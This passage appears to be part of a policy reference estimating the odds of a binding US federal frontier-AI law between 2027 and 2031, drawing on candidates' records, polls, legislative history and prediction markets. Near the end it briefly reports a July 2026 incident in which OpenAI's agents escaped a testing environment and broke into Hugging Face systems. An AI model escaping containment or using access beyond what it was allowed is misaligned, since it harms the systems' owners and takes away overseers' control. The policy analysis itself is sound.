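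A bill like FRONTIER partly addresses that second worry, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. Vance could also oppose it by arguing that the same few companies would help shape the tests. Populist distrust of the AI companies doesn't necessarily lead to support for federal rules.

If Ron DeSantis became president and signed a federal AI law, it might let states go further, which Trump has shown little sign of accepting. As governor of Florida, DeSantis proposed state AI protections in December 2025 and argued that Trump could not override state laws by executive order. *Ron DeSantis Surges in Prediction Markets As 2028 Presidential Contender* (Charles, 2026) reported that he rose in betting on the Republican nomination after the midterms. Marco Rubio would find it awkward to campaign against voluntary agreements, because the administration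 he serves as secretary of state prefers them.

The Democratic nomination is wide open. In late August, Polymarket's *Democratic Presidential Nominee 2028* had Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez at 21 percent, Ossoff at 16 and Gavin Newsom at 15. The day after the midterms, Ossoff was at 24 percent for the nomination, up nine points in a day, and 18 percent for the presidency, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Odds Put Ossoff Ahead in Early 2028 Presidential Field* (2026). Those odds imply a 75 percent chance that Ossoff would win the general election if nominated. That is far above the 58 percent chance Kalshi gave a Democratic win, so either bettors think Ossoff is an unusually strong candidate or prices two years out aren't very reliable.

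Newsom has the most direct experience of frontier AI legislation. As governor of California, he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not companies used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. In September 2026, while Congress was stalled, he issued an executive order on AI. Curi (2026), in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, treated the order as part of his preparation for a presidential campaign. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, another possible candidate whom Curi discusses, signed the state law that requires annual audits.

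Newsom's veto suggests that a Democratic president could block an approval law even if Congress were willing to pass it. But California has many AI companies and depends on their taxes, so a president might have less reason than its governor to regulate them lightly. AI has also advanced a great deal since the veto in 2024.

The other leading Democrats are harder to place on frontier models:

- Ocasio-Cortez has sponsored a bill letting victims sue over sexual deepfakes and is politically close to Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence.
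- Harris led much of the Biden administration's public work on AI. In a 2023 speech in London, she called companies' voluntary commitments a first step and said that AI safety should include everyday harms as well as catastrophes.
- Pete Buttigieg argued in 2025 that the country was underreacting to AI, with an emphasis on what it would do to jobs and society.
- Ossoff voted with 98 other senators in 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws, a vote that reveals almost nothing about federal duties.

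Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, expects AI to be a central issue in the race, partly because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later under pressure from Trump. Stokel-Walker notes that Vance reportedly had a role in Huang's return. Democrats could therefore attack Vance over AI without mentioning safety tests. A president who won on chips, jobs or electricity prices might not feel obliged to pursue frontier AI rules.

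### What voters want from the next president

In December 2026, Transformer, a news site about AI, published a poll whose main finding was that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown (Hashim et al.). Most of the bills before Congress would not meet that demand, though SAFE's limits on how fast models gain capabilities come closest.

Other polls show unease about the pace of AI, but the numbers vary. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll of voters, about half said "too fast" (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

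About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, the argument Trump and Vance use most often against regulation. But respondents could call several goals very important without choosing between them.

Voter support for an AI plan is also broad but vague. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combined regulation with job protection, so a candidate could satisfy many of these voters with a retraining program alone.

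Neither party has a settled advantage on AI. Although 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it, few in the AP-NORC poll thought one party would handle it better. Candidates in both parties can therefore compete for voters on the issue. Just before the midterms, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats had already made fear of AI a campaign theme. Vague campaign promises would leave the new president free to seek a law of almost any strength.

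### A new president's other priorities

A president elected in 2028 would have a fresh mandate, and Congress usually passes more major laws early in a presidency. But an AI bill would have to compete in those months with the other bills the party had been waiting to pass. Two attempts at health care reform show what can happen to a president's first priority and to the bills waiting behind it.

Bill Clinton took office in 1993 with 258 Democrats in the House and 57 in the Senate, almost the same numbers that Democrats will have in January 2027. He promised a health care bill within 100 days. His task force took much longer, and the fight over his first budget took up the spring and summer. The budget passed the Senate in August only because Vice President Al Gore broke a tie. Congress then turned to a North American trade agreement. Members did not get the health bill until the autumn, and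 it was more than 1,300 pages long.

By then Democrats had split over several rival plans, and many Republicans had decided to oppose any bill. Senate leaders gave up in September 1994. Democrats are similarly divided over AI now, and a new administration that spent its first year writing its own bill could lose its best chance in the same way.

Barack Obama left most of the drafting of the Affordable Care Act to Congress. Senator Max Baucus, who chaired the Finance Committee, spent months looking for Republican support but got one Republican vote in committee and none on the floor. Senate Democrats passed the bill 60–39 on December 24, 2009, during the roughly four months when they had 60 votes. They then lost the 60th vote in a Massachusetts special election, so the House had to accept the Senate's version as it stood, and the two chambers made some changes through a separate budget bill.

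The climate bill of the same Congress may be a better guide to AI. The House passed it in June 2009, while the Senate was focused mostly on health care, and the Senate never voted on it. A frontier AI bill would probably also be the president's second or third priority, behind living costs or health care.

A frontier AI law has some advantages over both. It would cost the government little and impose duties on only a few companies, while health care reform affected nearly every family and employer. Smaller bills can pass quickly under a new president if Congress has already worked on them. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Clinton signed one 16 days after taking office.

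Tobacco regulation is the closest parallel. In July 2008 the House voted 326–102 to have the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, although George W. Bush's White House had threatened a veto. Obama signed a similar bill in June 2009, after the Senate passed it 79–17. The largest cigarette company, Philip Morris, supported it. If Congress settled the text of an AI bill in 2027 and 2028 and Trump vetoed it, a Democratic successor could receive it to sign within months of taking office. Democrats would lose that advantage if they waited until 2029 to agree among themselves.

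### If a law passes before 2029

Trahan argues that the next president will inherit whatever Congress "builds, or fails to build" in the next two years. If Congress passes even a modest law, the new government will have to decide whether to strengthen it, keep it or repeal it.

A modest law could make a stricter one harder to pass. In the earlier invented example, the fourth Republican senator would accept a law as strict as 40 if none existed. A 2027 law at 10 would lower that limit to 30, and after a law at 20 the senator would have no reason to accept anything stricter. Democrats who expected to win in 2028 would have to weigh some protection now against a stronger law later. This choice matters much less if they end the filibuster, because they would no longer need the fourth Republican.

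The example leaves out what happens after a law takes effect. Incident reports might reveal unknown dangers, and auditors would gain experience with tests that don't exist yet. Companies that had already paid to comply might accept somewhat stricter rules, or want them for their competitors. Congress tightened the 1965 limits on car exhaust after five years, when the public was alarmed about pollution. But it passed a weak law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and took 40 years to overhaul it.

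Preemption is another risk for Democrats. If they let a federal law override state rules in 2027 in return for published safety plans, they would have little left to offer in exchange for mandatory tests in 2029. A temporary override would preserve some of their bargaining power. The one in the June draft lasted three years, so if Congress enacted something similar in December 2027, developers would need a new deal by the end of 2030 to keep it.

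A law would also be hard to repeal. A Republican government would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, as Democrats would to strengthen the law. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 even though they used reconciliation, which can't be filibustered. Fewer voters would defend an AI law than a health insurance program, but the filibuster would protect it.

Agency rules are easier to undo. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress can cancel rules finished in roughly the last five months of the previous session. The Senate needs only a simple majority, and the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. If Congress passed SAFE in the summer of 2027, the Commerce Department might still be finishing its testing rules in the autumn of 2028. A Republican president and Congress could cancel those rules in 2029 without repealing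 the act. A Democratic government could use the same power against weak rules written under Trump, but it might struggle to replace them.

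## Estimating the odds for 2027–28 and 2029–30

A binding federal law on frontier AI has about a 27 percent chance of passing between January 2027 and January 2029. If none passes by then, the chance for the following two years is about 38 percent. A law by January 2031 is therefore slightly more likely than not. These estimates are this reference's own. Published forecasts are of limited help because most of them predate the midterms or count something other than a binding statute.

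### What commentators predict

Hashim predicted a testing and approval law in the first few months of 2027 and thought strict liability for developers and pauses on data center construction might even be considered. But he gave no probability and added that "with Trump, nothing is certain". A month later, Hashim and colleagues wrote that one Republican backer for the SAFE AI Act "does not equal passage".

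Casey Burgat told Stevenson that he saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking, but he was talking about Congress in general. In the same article, Adrienne Ramsay, a former congressional and federal budget official, said the election had given Democrats a strong defensive hand and "a modest offensive one". In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) takes a middle view, that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state rules.

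Burgat and Hashim could both be right, one about Congress and the other about AI, because AI divides the parties less neatly than most subjects do. The weakest part of Hashim's forecast is the date. Gold reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. Six days later, in September 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". If well-connected reporters can't tell a week ahead whether senators will introduce a bill, a forecast that one will become law within a few months deserves little weight.

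### What the markets count

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without any trading.

The question with the most forecasters is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. Manifold has a copy under the same title that gives the full terms. To qualify, a requirement must apply to a private company that develops or deploys AI, and must aim to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or potential for misuse. It must also apply because of the model's general capability, so rules about one application or audience don't count. Incident reporting would be enough. A federal version of California's SB 53 would qualify, but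 so would an executive order, which doesn't need a vote in Congress.

Traders watched that second possibility closely. In the spring, an automated account on Manifold raised its estimate from 12 to 45 percent, mainly because the White House was studying an order to vet new models. The June order made the review voluntary and cut the review period to 30 days, from up to 90 in an earlier version, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

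Kalshi and Polymarket count only acts of Congress, but their lists of qualifying provisions leave out much of what frontier AI bills contain. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the rules for its contract, requires a law that forbids the creation of products using large language models, limits how companies train the models, bars some uses, or restricts international trade in them. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists Polymarket's terms, which are similar but include a requirement for human oversight instead of trade restrictions. Neither list mentions safety plans, incident reports or tests. Both markets might therefore count a ban on companion chatbots for children but exclude a binding reporting law.

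The prices also changed a lot in a few months. Kalshi's fell from 32 percent around March 2026 (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*) to 17 percent on June 3 (ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). Polymarket's fell from 13 percent on May 30 (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*) to 9 percent a few days later (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*).

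RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had the strictest terms and covered 2025. A law had to mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory standards or an enforcement mechanism. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not count. Forecasters finished at 1 percent, and no such law passed. Kalshi's contract for the same year was trading at one cent in December, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. Trump had signed the Take It Down Act seven months earlier, so traders did not expect that act to count.

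Only one of the larger questions runs to the end of Trump's term. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) reports a 35 percent chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. This forecast dates from August 2025, before the Mythos model, the state laws and the Democratic landslide. Since an executive order is much easier to issue than a statute is to pass, the implied chance of a statute was well below 35 percent.

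Manifold has several questions closer to testing and approval laws, but some have few traders. One of them, *When will a national law be in force in the US*, counts only laws that require some form of safety evaluation or licensing. Its four traders put the chance at 69 percent before 2029 and 66 percent before 2030. These estimates can't both be right, because a law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030.

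In the table, a dash marks a figure that is not available.

| Question | Estimate | Date | Participation | Compared with a binding frontier statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, by end of 2025 | 1% | End of 2025 | – | Broader, since it covers any AI regulation |
| Metaculus, 2026 | 21% | July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Weaker, since executive orders count |
| Manifold copy of that question | 26% | About May 2026 | 34 traders | The same |
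| Metaculus, by January 20, 2029 | 35% | August 2025 | – | Weaker, since regulations and executive orders count |
| Kalshi contract, 2026 | 17% | June 3, 2026 | $7,100 traded | Different, since export limits count and reporting may not |
| Polymarket contract, 2026 | 9% | Early June 2026 | About 600 traders, $99,000 traded | Different, since bans on some uses count and reporting may not |
| Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, limits by model size or computation, by January 3, 2027 | 13% | October 2025 | – | Narrower |
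| Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, related question on a frontier license by 2028 | 49% | About February 2026 | – | Close to an approval law |
| Manifold, law in force before 2029 | 69% | – | 4 traders | Close to a testing law |

The 49 percent figure for a required license is hard to believe. At about the same time, Manifold traders gave a 16 percent chance that a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would oversee AI by the end of 2027. Another Manifold question, about mandatory licensing or vetting in 2026, stood at about 35 percent when one trader bet against it, putting the true chance at 15 to 18 percent.

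Betting prices on the CLARITY Act, a recent crypto bill, show how far deadlines and bad news can move a price. After a Senate setback in September 2026, bettors gave the bill a 27 percent chance of becoming law before 2028, according to Francis's *CLARITY Act Fail* (2026). Polymarket had it at 5 percent on October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). Part of the gap may come from different deadlines. For the same reason, prices for an AI law in 2026 can't simply be applied to 2027–28.

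### Three steps in the first period

For each strength of law, the chance of enactment between January 2027 and January 2029 is

P(law) = P(H) × P(C | H) × P(E | H and C)

H means the House passes a text at least that strong. C means the text then gets through the Senate, including cloture, and the chambers resolve any remaining differences. E means the president signs it, lets it become law unsigned, or vetoes it and is overridden. The vertical bar means "given". A section of the defense bill counts the same as a separate bill.

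Each cell gives low, central and high values in percent.

| Strength | House passage | Senate, given the House | Enactment, given both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding statute | 65 / 85 / 95 | 25 / 45 / 65 | 45 / 70 / 85 | 7 / **27** / 52 |
| Testing law or stronger | 55 / 75 / 90 | 20 / 35 / 55 | 35 / 60 / 80 | 4 / **16** / 40 |
| Approval law | 20 / 40 / 70 | 5 / 20 / 35 | 25 / 50 / 70 | under 1 / **4** / 17 |

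House passage is the easiest step. Democrats can lose 42 of their 260 members and still have 218 votes, their leaders control the floor, and Trahan already has a testing bill. The low value reflects the failure of the 2022 privacy bill and the Democrats' disagreement over what to do first. An approval law is less likely to pass because the party's business-friendly members prefer milder bills. The high value of 70 percent assumes that those members vote for a bill like SAFE, perhaps expecting the Senate to weaken it.

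In the Senate, the central value for any binding statute is slightly under 50 percent because Josh Hawley's is the only reasonably secure Republican vote. Even strong support in both chambers may not produce an agreed text, as has happened with the children's safety bills since 2024. The low value gives more weight to the collapse of the September talks. The high value assumes Sarah Binder is right that Republicans will come to support a statute in groups. An approval requirement gets 20 percent rather than near zero because Thune and Cruz discussed a power to block unsafe models.

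The values for enactment apply only to bills that have already won at least four Republican senators, so they are higher than Trump's promise to be "Mr. Veto" might suggest. Cameron's veto rate for very important bills would suggest a value of about 80 percent. Trump's two second-term vetoes are a reason to go lower, as is Philip Wallach's expectation, reported by Stevenson, that Democrats will pass some popular proposals knowing that he will veto them.

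Trump's voluntary arrangements could raise or lower the odds. The September accord with AI companies includes internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that the White House task force and the companies agreed on December 3 to deadlines for four of the accord's central goals. Meeting those deadlines would weaken the case for a statute, but it would also make it harder to argue that a law imposing the same duties is unreasonable.

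The central results imply an 11 percent chance of a law that requires only reporting, a 12 percent chance of one that requires testing but not approval, a 4 percent chance of one that requires approval, and a 73 percent chance of no binding law. Hashim predicted an approval law within months.

The low and high results require every input to be wrong in the same direction. That is possible, because a single event such as a deep recession or a disaster could affect all three steps, but it is unlikely. A more realistic range for the probability of any binding statute is 15 to 40 percent.

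### Why treating the steps as independent gives too low an answer

The same Republican senators who decide cloture also watch what Trump wants. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that he would accept the kind of bill Congress could send him. If he would, a bill that has passed the House has a 60 percent chance in the Senate. If he wouldn't, it has a 30 percent chance. The overall chance in the Senate is

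0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45

which is the central value in the table. Of those 45 points, 30 come from cases where Trump would accept the bill. His chance of accepting a bill that has cleared the Senate is therefore 30/45, or 67 percent. If Congress overrides one veto in ten, the chance of enactment rises to 70 percent.

A forecaster who treated the steps as independent would assume a 50 percent chance that Trump signs, plus 5 points for overrides, regardless of what the Senate had done. The estimate would then be 0.85 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 21 percent instead of 27.

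The mistake gets worse as the number of steps grows. Ten steps (a hearing, a markup, a committee vote and so on) with an 85 percent chance each multiply out to about a 20 percent chance of a law. But a bill that reaches its eighth step usually has determined sponsors, willing leaders and public attention, all of which help with the ninth, so the later steps should have much higher chances than they would for an average bill.

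### The second period

Who governs in 2029 matters more than any one step, so the estimate for January 2029 to January 2031 adds up five cases. Each entry gives the chance of a law in those two years if Congress has not already passed one at least as strong.

| Government in 2029 | Probability | Any binding statute | Testing law or stronger | Approval law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, fewer than 60 senators | 48% | 45% | 31% | 11% |
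| Democratic, 60 or more senators | 8% | 65% | 50% | 22% |
| Democratic president, Republicans hold a chamber | 4% | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Republican president, Democrats hold a chamber | 35% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| Republican in all three | 5% | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| **Weighted total** | 100% | **38%** | **24%** | **8%** |

For any binding statute, the total is 0.48 × 45 + 0.08 × 65 + 0.04 × 30 + 0.35 × 25 + 0.05 × 20, or about 38.

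The 45 percent in the first row is a weighted average of two situations. In the one case in four where Democrats weaken the filibuster enough to help an AI bill, the chance of a binding statute would be about 65 percent. Under the current rules, it would be about 38 percent.

Even with the presidency and both chambers, a party that has promised to regulate AI has only a 38 percent chance of passing a binding law. The chance in 2027–28 is higher, at 51 percent, if Trump would accept a bill, because a Republican president who wants a law can bring Republican senators along much better than a Democrat can. A crowded first-year agenda and the approaching midterm would also count against a bill in 2029–30.

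The Republican rows are lower but not negligible, because a new Republican president could still trade federal duties for preemption.

Lowering the chance of any binding statute under each kind of government (to 25, 45, 10, 10 and 8 percent) reduces the total to 20 percent. Raising it (to 65, 85, 50, 45 and 40 percent) increases the total to 58 percent. Both totals use the same odds of control, which are also uncertain.

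### Combining the two periods

The chance of a law by January 2031 is

P(by 2031) = P₁ + (1 − P₁) × P(law in second period | none in first)

The chance that any binding statute passes in 2027–28 or 2029–30 is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.38, or about 55 percent. The chance is 36 percent for a testing law or stronger and 12 percent for an approval law.

The estimate for the second period must assume that no law passed in the first, because that failure is evidence of how hard the problem is. Suppose it is equally likely that the parties can or can't settle the dispute over state laws. If they can, a binding statute has a 45 percent chance in the first period and a 60 percent chance in the second. If they can't, the chances are 9 and 25 percent. Before the first period's outcome is known, the average chances are 27 percent for the first period and 42.5 percent for the second.

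If the first period then passes without a law, the chance that the dispute can be settled falls from 50 to 38 percent:

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.91) = 0.38

The chance for the second period also falls, to 0.38 × 60 + 0.62 × 25, or 38 percent. Using 42.5 percent by mistake would give 58 percent by 2031 instead of 55. The gap is small here but would be larger if the two possibilities were further apart.

The odds for 2029–30 also depend on how an earlier bill fails. If Trump vetoed a bill, a Democratic president would have a finished text to start from in 2029, as with tobacco regulation, but if the bill stalled in committee over preemption, the next Congress would still have to resolve that dispute.

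### Comparison with the historical record

Prominent campaigns to regulate an industry have succeeded at a rate of about 20 to 25 percent per Congress. The central estimate of 27 percent is slightly higher because leading developers accept some federal rules, the White House is already asking for outside auditors, and AI gets far more public attention than most regulatory subjects. It is not much higher because the rate for broad digital campaigns is only 8 percent, and Casey Newton has warned about years of hearings that produced little. The current Congress's record is another reason for caution. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act.

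The counts of serious bills from 1947 to 1992 give a similar number. Under divided government, 47 percent of the bills the president supported became law, compared with 5 percent of those he opposed. If Trump is equally likely to support or oppose a bill, the average is 26 percent. The three-step estimate gives 51 percent if he would accept a bill and 3 percent if he wouldn't. The two estimates aren't independent, because the same history influenced the choice of inputs for the three-step estimate.

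The difference between divided and unified government is a little larger in these estimates than the law counts suggest. A binding statute has about a 48 percent chance of passing under unified Democratic government in 2029. The 27 percent chance for 2027–28 is 0.56 times as high, while the studies imply a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.9. But those studies average over all kinds of bills, including many that a unified government doesn't care about. Nearly every Democrat wants some AI law, and a Democratic president would remove the threat of a veto.

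If each of the two Congresses had a 20 to 25 percent chance of enacting a binding law, the chance of getting one by 2031 would be 36 to 44 percent, compared with the estimate's 55 percent. Most of that gap comes from the 56 percent chance of unified Democratic government. If the Democrats' odds in 2028 are worse than that, the four-year figure should be lower.

### What would change the answer most

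The table shows the chance of any binding statute in the period named, depending on whether each condition holds.

| Condition | Period | Chance that it holds | Law if it holds | Law if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump would accept a binding bill | 2027–28 | 50% | 51% | 3% | 48 points |
| A serious AI incident occurs | 2027–28 | 30% | 45% | 19% | 26 points |
| Democrats accept some preemption | 2027–28 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 24 points |
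| The Senate weakens the filibuster | 2027–28 | 5% | 32% | 27% | 5 points |
| Democrats with fewer than 60 senators weaken the filibuster | 2029–30 | 25% | 65% | 38% | 27 points |
| A Democrat wins the presidency | 2029–30 | 60% | 47% | 24% | 23 points |

The differences can't be added together, because the conditions affect one another. Preemption, for instance, helps mainly by making Trump more willing to sign.

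Trump's willingness to accept a bill affects the estimate far more than any other input. Each ten-point increase in the chance that he would accept one raises the chance of a law by about five points. Setting his chance of accepting at 25 percent lowers the estimate for 2027–28 to 15 percent, and setting it at 75 percent raises the estimate to 39 percent. Readers who disagree with the central estimate probably disagree about this input, and the evidence for it is mostly a few conflicting remarks.

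If Democrats accepted partial or temporary preemption of state laws, the chance of House passage would fall from about 90 to 80 percent, because some members would refuse. But the chance of Senate passage would rise from 35 to 60 percent, and the chance of enactment after that would rise from 55 to 85 percent. These estimates don't measure whether the trade is worth making, since they would count a law that replaced stricter state rules with published safety plans as a success.

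To count as serious here, an incident must kill people in the United States or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and investigators must clearly tie it to a frontier model. The estimated chance of a law after such an incident is 45 percent. The response to the September 11 attacks might suggest a higher figure, but no federal law has followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Giella reports that the incident alarmed members of Congress and led to calls for regulation.

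An incident might also lead to a law that wouldn't count for this forecast. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would direct the government's standards agency to write standards for tracking AI agents, which by itself wouldn't bind any developer. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to counting, and it would also let three senior officials step in when an AI system was causing harm. Even after an incident, experts might not agree on the remedy. Bill Gates told NBC that the talk of kill switches showed "how nontechnical various people are", and he prefers mandatory monitoring.

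Filibuster reform barely matters before 2029 because Trump can veto whatever a simple majority passes. After that, it could matter more than an incident or preemption does now, especially for the strictest laws. With a Democratic president and fewer than 60 Democratic senators, an approval law would have about a 7 percent chance of passing under the current rules and about 22 percent without the sixty-vote requirement.
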